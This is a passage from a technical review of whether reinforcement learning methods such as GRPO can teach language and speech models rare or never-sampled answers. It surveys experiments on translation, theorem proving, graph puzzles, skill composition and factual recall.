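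This calculation treats the transcript as a single choice. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO's ratios as token-level, which is less restrictive. The probability of a five-token name could then rise by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, in one batch, and the same increase would take about 210 groups. More than half of those would pass before the first success. Clipping also matters only if the developer takes several steps on the same batch, because ρ is exactly 1 on the first step. He and colleagues note that standard implementations take only one step. The learning rate then limits the gain, and the main obstacle is still the wait for a success.

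### A reply from machine translation

Choshen and colleagues had concluded that training mostly strengthens tokens a translation system already prefers. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued that the earlier experiments had neglected two standard tools, sampling temperature and a reward baseline. The baseline, here a running average of past rewards, lets training push the system away from below-average translations.

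Temperature can greatly change the chance of sampling a rare item. In the earlier example of four transcripts, where the correct one had a probability of 0.001, a temperature of 1.2 raises the chance of drawing it to about 0.003, and a temperature of 0.8 lowers it to about 0.0002.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer first trained a German–English system on the same collection they had used to pre-train it. A higher temperature and the baseline each moved more correct tokens out of the lowest rank. They concluded that upward movement is "feasible and not a principled problem". Translation quality improved only slightly, from a BLEU score of 34.12 to at most 34.68, probably because the system had little left to learn from text it had already been trained on.

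They then took a system trained on one collection and adapted it to another. The reward was the BLEU score of each sampled translation, so the system never saw the reference translations themselves.

| Training on the new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Self-training | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, temperature 1.2 | 21.58 |
| Policy gradient | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, temperature 0.8 | 23.82 |
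| Policy gradient with baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training, which, like GRPO, compares several sampled translations of the same sentence, achieved about three quarters of the gain from supervised fine-tuning. Training with a constant reward produced no gain, so the improvement must have come from the information in the reward. This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a translation system more confident.

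The evidence about rare items is weaker. BLEU counts all words, so the system could have gained several points by learning the common phrases of the new domain. The temperature results also conflict, since a higher temperature helped low-ranked tokens in the first experiment but a lower one gave better BLEU scores in the second. Raising the temperature makes all unlikely outputs more common, and most of them are wrong.

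Kiegeland and Kreutzer also concede that all of these methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn any reward.

### A word whose starting frequency is known

Experiments with single words test the optimistic view more directly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to write short texts containing the word "WikiLeaks". A text earned a reward of 1 if it contained the word and 0 if it didn't.

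The word was rare in the original model's texts, but reported rates differ. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, found "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every 100,000 texts from the same model, while Korbak and colleagues give 1 in 100,000. The earlier figure is probably closer. Korbak and colleagues also give a rate of 1 in 10,000 for "amazing", which Khalifa and colleagues found in about 46 of every 10,000 texts.

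All four training methods made "WikiLeaks" common. With REINFORCE, every text contained it by the end. The share was 68% with a method from Ziegler and colleagues that adds a KL penalty, 75% with Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), and 77% with a version of GDC that adds a baseline. GDC trains the model toward GPT-2's own distribution restricted to texts that contain the word. It weights each successful text by its target probability divided by the probability of drawing it, so a success the model was unlikely to draw counts for more.

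REINFORCE's perfect score is misleading because its texts had degenerated into repetition. In the earlier experiments, it produced strings such as "Wikileaks from of Wikileaks", which satisfy the reward but are useless as text. The other three methods kept the variety of the original model's writing. GDC reached only 65% for the more common word "amazing", so rarity was not what limited its score.

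The number of draws explains much of this success. Korbak and colleagues trained for 4,500 rounds with 512 texts each, or about 2.3 million texts. Even if training had changed nothing, "WikiLeaks" would have appeared about 180 times at the higher starting frequency and about 23 times at the lower one. Every draw could produce that word, whereas in speech recognition, training can reward a name only on recordings in which someone says it, and each recording gets only a few draws.

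Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether early successes make later ones easier to find. They trained GPT-2 to produce "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which started at frequencies of about 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 respectively. One version always sampled from the original model, while the other switched to sampling from the trained model whenever it had moved closer to the target. The second version learned faster, and its lead was larger for rarer words. If Ling and Ye did sample only from the pretrained recogniser, they lost this benefit, which matters most for rare words.

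Even so, the word's appearance did not guarantee that it would become common. In the earlier experiments, Khalifa and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen texts from the model trained with Ziegler's method, and none contained "Wikileaks". If the true share had been 68%, as in the later experiments, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 9,000. Korbak and colleagues found the method very unstable, which may explain the difference.

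"WikiLeaks" was also latent in the sense used here, since GPT-2 already produced it occasionally. The reward did not depend on whether the word was right in its context, so the task was easier than learning which recording contains which name.

### How a rare correct answer can lose to a common one

The main objection to the optimistic view is that a model may not learn a rare answer even if it samples that answer and is rewarded for it. He et al. tested this in formal theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean verifies each proof, so the reward is reliable. They trained a prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The trained prover solved more theorems than the original model when both had 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when both had several hundred.

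To find out why, they ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their original probability, then checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. The more probable a correct proof had been at the start, the more often its probability had risen. The least probable ones almost never became more probable, although the model had sampled them and they had earned the full reward.

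He and colleagues suspect the optimiser, since GRPO's objective does not itself favour common proofs. But competition within the softmax can produce the same pattern. Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.69 is spread over many wrong attempts. Correct proofs earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.31. Per draw, and before multiplying by the step size, the expected change in a correct proof's score is its probability times 0.69, which is 0.207 for the common proof and 0.0069 for the rare one. Both scores rise, but a proof's log-probability changes by the change in its own score minus the probability-weighted average change in all scores, which is about 0.062. For the rare proof, that is 0.0069 − 0.062, or about −0.055, so it becomes less likely on average even though it earns the full reward whenever it appears.

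He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, an "unlikeliness reward", reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if it is among the more probable attempts. The second takes several steps on each batch, so that common proofs reach the clipping limit first and the later steps act on the rare ones. The untrained prover solved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 in a single pass through them, compared with 8,008 when it took two steps per batch and 8,065 with both remedies. The improved versions also had a stronger KL penalty, but that change alone did little for the rarest proofs.

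Plyusov and colleagues looked at a related problem, in which an update reinforces common correct answers while the group contains no rare one. If all correct answers together have probability μ and the rare ones have probability τ, the chance of this in a group of N is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For the theorem above, with μ = 0.31 and τ = 0.01, the chance that a group causes an update without including the rare proof is 41% for a group of 2, 87% for a group of 8, 72% for a group of 32 and 28% for a group of 128. The risk is greatest at the common group sizes in between, because very small groups often have equal rewards and so cause no update, while very large ones usually include the rare proof.

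Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Before training, the model scored 10.9% on pass@1 and 70.5% on pass@256. The last column of the table shows how much training raised the negative log-likelihood of a fixed set of correct solutions that were unlikely under the original model. A higher figure means these solutions became less probable.

| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss on rare solutions |
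|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct samples. With γ = 0.5, a group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%. At a group size of 8, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. But lowering the learning rate alone raised it to 69.2%, and a KL penalty raised it to 72.0%, so much of the benefit on these tests may come from changing the model less.

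Competition between correct answers should matter less for names, since a drink on a menu usually has one correct spelling. In the simple softmax model, a single correct item always gains on average. But when Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes with only one correct route each, pass@k still fell early in training. By the end, pass@256 was between 67.3% and 76.9% with GRPO, depending on group size, and between 75.9% and 96.5% with F-GRPO. Since the correct route had no correct rival within its maze, the loss must have come from training on other mazes. A recogniser could lose a rare name in the same way while it learns common ones.

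### Climbing through near misses

Partial credit can make a complete success come sooner. In the earlier example of a five-piece name, each correct piece has a probability of 0.25, and we assume that a mistake in one piece does not affect the others. If only the complete name earns a reward, the expected push on the score of each correct piece is 0.25⁵ × 0.75, because all five must be right in the same draw. If each correct piece earns a fifth of the reward, the push is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.75, which is about 51 times as strong. As the pieces become more likely, the complete name also becomes more likely, even if the recogniser has not yet produced it.

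Reinforcement can build a rare item from its pieces only if the model already produces some of them, the reward rises as the output gets closer to the correct one, and learning a piece makes the complete item more likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation setup largely met these conditions, because BLEU gives credit for short matching phrases and their pretrained system already produced many of them. A randomly initialized system would have produced no matching phrases to reward.

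It also matters whether the reward counts errors by word or by letter. Shivakumar and colleagues' graded reward counts wrong words, so it can help a recogniser get the rest of an order right. But if the drink's name is a single word, every misspelling of it counts as one error, so a close attempt gets the same reward as a distant one. A reward that counts wrong letters would favour the closer attempt.

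Rewarding similar spelling can also reinforce the wrong word. Suppose a customer says "matcha", and the recogniser's eight samples contain only "coffee" and "mocha". A reward based on letters scores "mocha" higher, and GRPO gives it a positive advantage because its score is above the group's average. Training then makes the recogniser more likely to write "mocha" when it hears "matcha". *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general problem with graded rewards in GRPO, where training can reinforce failed answers and the model may then settle on them before it finds the correct one.

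## The case that training on some items carries over to others

The third view is that a model can learn an item it has never sampled, because training on other items raises that item's probability. A recogniser's scores all depend on the same parameters, so an update that rewards "cappuccino" on one recording slightly changes the probability of every name on every other recording. If these changes can help the model learn unsampled items, the pessimistic argument fails, because it assumes that they do not.

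The size of this side effect follows from the REINFORCE update. If the model samples output y with advantage A, the log-probability of another output z, possibly for a different input, changes for small steps by about

Δ log p(z) ≈ η · A · (∇ log p(y) · ∇ log p(z))

The product in brackets is positive if the parameter changes that make y more likely also make z more likely, negative if they make z less likely, and zero if they don't affect z. The reward for y contains no information about z, so training on y helps z only if what the model learns from y also holds for z.

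### How a name could become likelier without being sampled

Training on some items may improve a general habit that helps with others, such as how closely a speech recogniser follows the sound. Suppose the recogniser weighs each transcript by its fit to the audio multiplied by the frequency of its wording raised to a power α. A rare drink's name fits the audio five times as well as an everyday phrase but is a thousand times less common. With α = 1, the odds are 5 to 1,000, and the name has a probability of about 0.5%. If training on other drink orders lowers α to 0.5, the odds improve to about 5 to 32 and the probability rises to 14%. Every rare name would benefit, including those the recogniser had never produced. Recalling facts and searching for solutions are also general habits, and gains on factual questions that researchers kept out of training would suggest that these habits can improve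 in the same way.

Training could also move α the wrong way, and at α = 1.5 the name's probability falls to about 0.02%. This is a real possibility in Ling and Ye's set-up because their reward favours wording to which a language model assigns high probability.

A model may also learn to produce a rare name by combining known parts, since many names share word pieces. Suppose a recogniser writes "mochaccino" as "mocha" followed by "ccino", and gives the two pieces probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The whole name then has a probability of 0.005, and an 11% chance of appearing in 24 independent draws. If rewards for "cappuccino" raise the probability of "ccino" to 0.4 in both drinks, the probability of "mochaccino" rises to 0.2 and it will almost certainly appear. Training can then reward it directly, so carry-over only has to make the name likely enough to be sampled. These numbers are invented,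 and researchers have mostly tested combination with string functions and number puzzles, so for names this is a plausible guess.

Finally, a model may learn a step on an easier task that it also needs for a harder one. For example, a recogniser that learns to find the start and end of a drink's name in short, clear orders may then cope with long, noisy ones.

### Easier graphs that unlock harder ones

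Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested how easier tasks affect a model that earned no reward. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches leave a central node. The model reads a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. The difficulty depends on the number of branches (the degree) and the number of nodes along each branch (the path length). The task needs no outside knowledge, so a model's failure can't be due to a missing fact.

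On graphs of degree 10 and path length 10, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path. It evidently could not reliably follow even one randomly chosen branch without mistakes, because a model that could would be right one time in ten, and about 41% of its groups of five samples would contain a correct path.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on these graphs. One was a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and with no correct samples it had nothing to learn from. The other three contain features that should help when rewards are sparse:

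- VinePPO gives credit to single steps. It starts fresh continuations before and after each step and measures how much the step changes their success rate.
- Rewarding Progress does the same, but a different model, the prover, writes the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage varied attempts.

All four methods stayed at zero. The two step-by-step methods made each round of training about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran them about five times as long, but they still failed. All four methods did learn the task on graphs of degree 3 and path length 3, where the base model was right about 20% of the time.

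The step-by-step methods failed because their extra signal also depends on success. If every continuation fails both before and after a step, the step's measured value is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress much stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then had a non-zero value, but the model still learned nothing useful and often repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model in training, so a step that helped a prover did not help the model. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failures a very large weight when nearly every attempt fails, and these penalties also drove the model into repetition.

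Changing the training data worked. When half of the training graphs had degree 5 and path length 5, a model trained with ordinary GRPO without the standard deviation learned to solve the hard graphs as well. The hard graphs presumably began to produce rewards once the model had learned enough from the easier ones. The weaker of the two provers is even better evidence of carry-over. It was trained only on the graphs of degree 5 and path length 5, and it solved about 65% of the hard graphs although it had never earned a reward on one.

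Other easy graphs did not help. With graphs of degree 2 and path length 5, or of degree 5 and path length 2, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The model seems, from its written reasoning, to have learned a shortcut for each type. With only two branches, it looked at both and then answered. With branches only two nodes long, it looked the answer up in the list of connections and never had to go back and try another branch. The graphs of degree 5 and path length 5 ruled out both shortcuts, so the model had to follow a branch to its end, return and try the next.

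The explanation for the two-branch graphs seems incomplete. A model that followed any two of ten branches correctly would find the right end about one time in five, which would have produced some reward on the hard graphs. The actual model probably also failed to follow the longer branches to their ends.

Researchers often cannot tell in advance which easy examples will help, but Prakash and Buvanesh found that they did not have to choose. When they mixed all three easy types with the hard graphs in equal parts, the model learned to solve all of them. They suggest that easy examples teach sequences of actions that belong together, so the model searches among a few useful routines instead of a vast number of possible token sequences. They tested only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

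Training on easier problems can also fail to improve accuracy on harder ones, or even lower it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed. In some problems the model applied a series of steps to a known number, and in others it had to recover an unknown starting number from the result. Supervised fine-tuning on problems of 2 to 5 steps taught some models to work only forwards from the start, and others to work only backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning on more problems of the same length then lowered accuracy on problems of 6 to 9 steps, from 57.0% to 48.0% for the forward models and from 24.5% to 18.4% for the backward ones.

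Reinforcement learning on the longer problems helped only with the kind of problem that suited the models' method. The backward models rose from 38.9% to 96.0% at recovering an unknown start, while their accuracy at applying steps to a known number went from 11.9% to 11.6%. They trained on both kinds of problem, which use the same arithmetic and the same renamed numbers, but the gain on one did not carry over to the other. Models that had seen both methods before reinforcement learning learned to match the method to the problem and reached about 95% overall.

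### Whether separate skills combine

Researchers disagree more about whether a model trained on separate skills learns to combine them. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 mathematics problems at a time. Each training problem required one of two skills, and each test problem required both. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

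The separate skills often improved a lot. Accuracy on one type of problem about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. But most combinations gained only a few points, and the combination of divisors and roots gained nothing. The best two combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the practised skills with a related one. So some carry-over seems to occur when the practised skills closely match what the combined problem needs.

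Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that the model in such experiments has no incentive to learn to combine anything, because no training problem rewards it. They tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters or reversing it. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model could not guess what it did.

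Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model solved problems with the function definitions in view, and they fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function name meant. In the second, they split the functions into two groups and used reinforcement learning on one of them, with a reward only for the correct final string. They then tested the model on problems that used the other group. It had learned what these functions did in the first stage, but had not practised them, alone or combined, during reinforcement learning.

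| Second-stage training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on problems with four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, so the model had learned something more general than how to handle pairs. After training on single functions, the model ignored or misread the nesting in most of its wrong answers to three-function problems. After training on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

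Rejection fine-tuning's low score is surprising, because it also trains on the model's own correct answers to the same pairs. But it does not penalise wrong answers, and Yuan and colleagues refreshed its samples only between rounds, while reinforcement learning drew new ones at every step. Their experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast for a model trained from scratch on symbol-rewriting chains, where rejection fine-tuning improved early and then levelled off.

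The habit of combining also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player uses each of the given numbers once to build an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic operations of both Countdown and the string task, then used reinforcement learning on the string task alone. Accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% when this training included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model that had practised string pairs but had not learned Countdown's basic operations failed completely.

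He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry in problems about data structures, such as lists and search trees. They used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved the model's performance on those operations but helped little with sequences. Training on sequences improved its performance on sequences, and generally worked as well for single operations as training on them directly. Two other models showed the same pattern, and so did a small test in which a model had to call several software tools.

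Their explanation starts with accumulating errors. Let ε be the error rate on single operations and F the event that the model gets the final answer to a sequence wrong. They prove that

Pr[F] ≤ C · ε

where C measures how much more often a situation comes up in the sequences than in single-operation training, added up over all the steps. If errors can occur at every step, C is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound is therefore 30% at best, and independent errors would spoil about 26% of the answers. If the sequences contain situations that are rare in single-operation training, C is larger and the bound may guarantee nothing. The opposite direction is easier. If a mistake in the first step always spoils the final answer, a model that usually gets sequences right must also usually get the first step right.

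Sun and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and He, Li and colleagues agree that practising skills separately is seldom enough. There is also fairly good evidence that practising short combinations helps with longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

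Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only extend an existing ability to do so. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave one model worked examples of two-part problems, in which the second part used the answer to the first, while another model learned only the separate parts. After reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, the first model had improved substantially and the second had not improved. They conclude that reinforcement learning "does not learn composition from scratch", and note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, side with Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In their programming tasks, supervised fine-tuning taught models to combine operations if the examples had no shortcut solutions, and reinforcement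 learning preserved this ability without extending it to longer combinations.

The two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning started with shorter combined problems in one study than in the other. Yuan and colleagues' model started with two-part problems, while the model without worked examples in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts. Suppose a model can solve every part but manages to pass an answer on to the next part only one time in ten. It then solves 10% of two-part problems, 1% of three-part problems and 0.01% of five-part problems. A group of eight samples contains at least one success 57% of the time with two parts, 8% with three and less than 0.1% with five. Even if the two models were equally good at combining parts, the one that started with two-part problems would begin to learn almost at once, while the other would hardly begin. One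 could test this by giving the model in *Select and Improve* two-part problems during reinforcement learning instead of worked examples beforehand.

The studies differ in other ways too. Yuan and colleagues used a model about five times as large. They also used ordinary programming notation, func_2(func_16(x)), and nested function calls like this were almost certainly common in Llama's pre-training data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned their model for 20 epochs on about 2,000 solutions in a fixed format, which may have made it less likely to try anything else. The combined problems in *OMEGA* are of a harder kind, because Sun and colleagues designed them so that applying one skill after the other would not solve them.

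### Solutions of a shape that training left out

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) came closer to testing whether a model can learn an item it never sampled. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, and grouped the solutions by pattern. For example, 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. They removed all training puzzles built from this pattern and from 14 related four-number patterns. Before and after training, they drew 1,024 answers to each of ten test puzzles per pattern, so each count in the table is out of 10,240.

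| Removed pattern | Correct uses before training | Correct uses after training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The base model never used A/(B + C) + D correctly in 10,240 independent answers, which puts an upper limit of about 0.03% on its average rate. After training, the model used it correctly in 6% of answers, at least 200 times as often. This is strong evidence that training on some solutions can raise the rate of others from almost zero.

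Before training, the model had already written A/(B + C) + D 18 times across the whole test set, but never where it was the right answer, so it still had to learn when the pattern fits. Some of the remaining training puzzles may also have had a second solution that used one of the removed patterns. The reward checked only whether the expression reached the target, so the model could have occasionally been rewarded for such a solution.

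Larger puzzles avoid this problem, because no training puzzle had more than four numbers. The share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 2% to 68% with five numbers and from 1% to 41% with six. Supervised fine-tuning on correct expressions for the smaller puzzles reached only 33% with five numbers.

As with the graphs, the choice of training puzzles mattered. When Park and colleagues trained only on three-number puzzles, all three runs failed, and the model ended up earning only the small reward for correct formatting. All three runs also failed when the training set left out the hardest four-number patterns. Training only on four-number puzzles worked every time. Variety also seems to help, since one of three runs succeeded with a random 30% of the patterns, two with 40%, and all three with 50%.

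Even successful training helped some patterns more than others. Balanced patterns, such as (A + B)/(C + D), were the easiest to learn. Patterns like A/(B − C/D) were the hardest, because the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the long expression that follows. When Park and colleagues had the model write every operator before its numbers, long expressions on the left became about as hard as long expressions on the right, which supports their view that the need to plan ahead causes the difficulty. Training may therefore carry over to some unsampled solutions much later than to others, even when they use the same operations.

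### What other items cannot teach

In all of these experiments, the model already had the information it needed, or could work it out from the input. The graph puzzles list every connection, and Countdown needs only arithmetic. When He, Li and colleagues tested their models on tasks that required skills the training hadn't covered, such as building search trees for points in several dimensions, accuracy improved only modestly.

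The limit is clearest with Yuan and colleagues' functions. Their names are arbitrary, so practice with func_2 can teach a model how to handle nested functions but not what func_16 does. The model could combine functions it had not practised only because supervised fine-tuning had already taught it what they do.

The same limit applies to names. Suppose a café chain introduces a drink called "Kwik Brew", and the recogniser assigns equal probability to "Quick Brew" and "Kwik Brew". The two sound the same, so the recording doesn't show which spelling is right, and neither do rewards for correctly written lattes and muffins. If the chain already sold a "Kwik Latte" and a "Kwik Mocha", the recogniser could learn the pattern and apply it to the new drink. Without such a pattern, the recogniser needs one bit of information about the spelling that it can't get from any other item.

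Drawing more samples would not help either, because each spelling would already appear in about half of them. The recogniser needs either a transcript or a grader with access to the menu.

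## Whether a fact the model never states is missing or only suppressed

Training on other items cannot teach a model a fact it lacks, but it might bring out one that the model has stored and never states. Factual questions are a good test of whether a fact is missing or suppressed because their answers are names, dates and places that a model usually cannot work out from the question, like the drinks on Ling and Ye's menu.

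A model can stop stating a fact without losing it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer short questions or say "I don't know", using another language model as the grader. The grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers to training questions about capitals of former states. Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. Afterwards it said "I don't know", and it did the same for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had named correctly before, although none of them were in its training questions. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

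In that case the researchers knew the model had stored the facts, because it had stated them before. When a model has never stated a fact, the evidence has to be indirect, and much of it comes from testing what the model can recall after training on other facts.

### Facts kept out of training

Yang and colleagues used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer with only a name or phrase, without written reasoning, so that any improvement would come from direct recall. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference answer and could accept different wording. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, PopQA includes many questions about little-known people and works, and SimpleQA contains deliberately hard questions. Yang and colleagues searched each test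 set for questions about the same facts as the training questions and removed them.

| Accuracy before → after training (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

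Accuracy improved most on Natural Questions, by 13 to 16 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions and their correct answers changed accuracy on Natural Questions by only −0.7 to +2.6 points. Training on one question set also improved accuracy on the others, except when SimpleQA was involved.

Yang and colleagues took the test questions that the untrained model got wrong under greedy decoding and grouped them by the number of correct answers in 128 samples. On Natural Questions, training fixed the answers to about 84% of the questions with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and, depending on the model, between 6% and 13% of those with none.

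The 84% may have little to do with memory. If more than half of a model's samples are correct but its greedy answer is wrong, the correct answer's probability is probably split among several wordings, and training may only have concentrated it on one.

The questions with no correct samples are more informative, because the models never trained on these facts. Undersampling explains part of the result. As calculated earlier, an answer missed in all 128 samples can still have a probability of up to 2.3%, so the untrained models would have stated some of these facts within a few hundred draws. But a correct answer that starts below 2.3% must become more likely than every wrong answer before greedy decoding produces it. Direct reinforcement cannot explain that increase for a held-out fact, so either training on other questions made the fact easier to recall or the model made a lucky guess.

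If about 18% of the test questions had no correct samples, as in the training data, repairing 6–13% of them would add only 1 to 2 points of accuracy. So most of the gain on Natural Questions must have come from facts that the untrained models already stated at least once in 128 attempts.

The results for larger numbers of samples also suggest that the facts were already in the untrained model. One or two samples from a trained model yielded about as many correct answers as 16 or 32 from the untrained one, but the gap between the models narrowed substantially by 256 samples. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made stored facts more probable and did not add new ones.

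However, correct answers among 256 samples may include many lucky guesses. If the answer is a country and the model picks at random from 200, it has a 72% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts. The narrowing gap is therefore good evidence of stored knowledge only when there are many possible answers, as with the names of authors or spouses.

On SimpleQA, training changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of correct answers, which leaves the model with hardly any rewards. Models of this size may also lack the facts, or the training set may have been too small, with 2,000 questions compared with 10,000 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The result does not show which of these explanations is correct.

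### Training questions that start with no correct answers

Yang and colleagues also asked which training questions produced the improvement. They grouped the TriviaQA and Natural Questions training data by how many of 128 sampled answers to each question were correct, cut the groups to equal size, and trained a separate model on each.

| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
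|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no correct samples made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone was enough to get 83% of the full run's improvement. Training on them together with the middle group recovered all of it. The shares in the table add up to 184%, so the 83% does not mean that the questions with no correct samples caused 83% of the improvement in the full run.

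The models could learn from these questions because some correct answers appeared during training. Training drew 5 samples per question in each of 8 epochs, or 40 in total. If each sample has a fixed 1% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 40 samples is 33%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 4%. The average reward on these questions began close to zero and rose steadily, which fits the slow take-off described earlier.

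However, rewards on a training question can rise even if the model had never stored the fact. A model that picks at random from 200 countries has a 53% chance of missing the right one in all 128 draws, and then an 18% chance of hitting it at least once in 40 training draws. If training reinforces that lucky guess, the model may learn a fact that was absent before.

Models do memorise false statements that they happen to write during training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected false statements that six models wrote in their reasoning while answering factual questions. When the final answer was correct, the reward reinforced the whole output, including the false statement. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often than before. For false statements from questions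 outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. The effect was generally strongest on the hardest training questions, and it was almost as strong for statements that the model had retracted in the same reasoning.

Yue and Vance found something similar with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, because the model had learned which ones earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, about the rate expected by chance. A model can therefore memorise an answer it happens to sample, true or false, but the content does not carry over to other questions. A test of whether a fact was latent has to use facts the model did not train on.

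### Training on facts that a corpus does not contain

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to train a model on facts it lacked and test it on facts it had learned but did not state. For 5,000 PopQA questions, they counted how often the subject and the correct answer occurred within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, a large open collection of pre-training text. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions whose subject and answer never occurred together and which the model had answered wrongly in all three attempts. They tested it on 208 questions that it had also answered wrongly all three times, but whose subject and answer occurred together more than 100 times.

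The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres. The test questions were about other things, mostly composers, parents and capitals, so the model could not answer them by reusing the usual answers it had learned for one type of training question.

| Training method | Accuracy on the 208 test questions |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling, samples drawn once | 2.40% |
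| Rejection sampling, fresh samples for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, samples drawn once | 3.37% |
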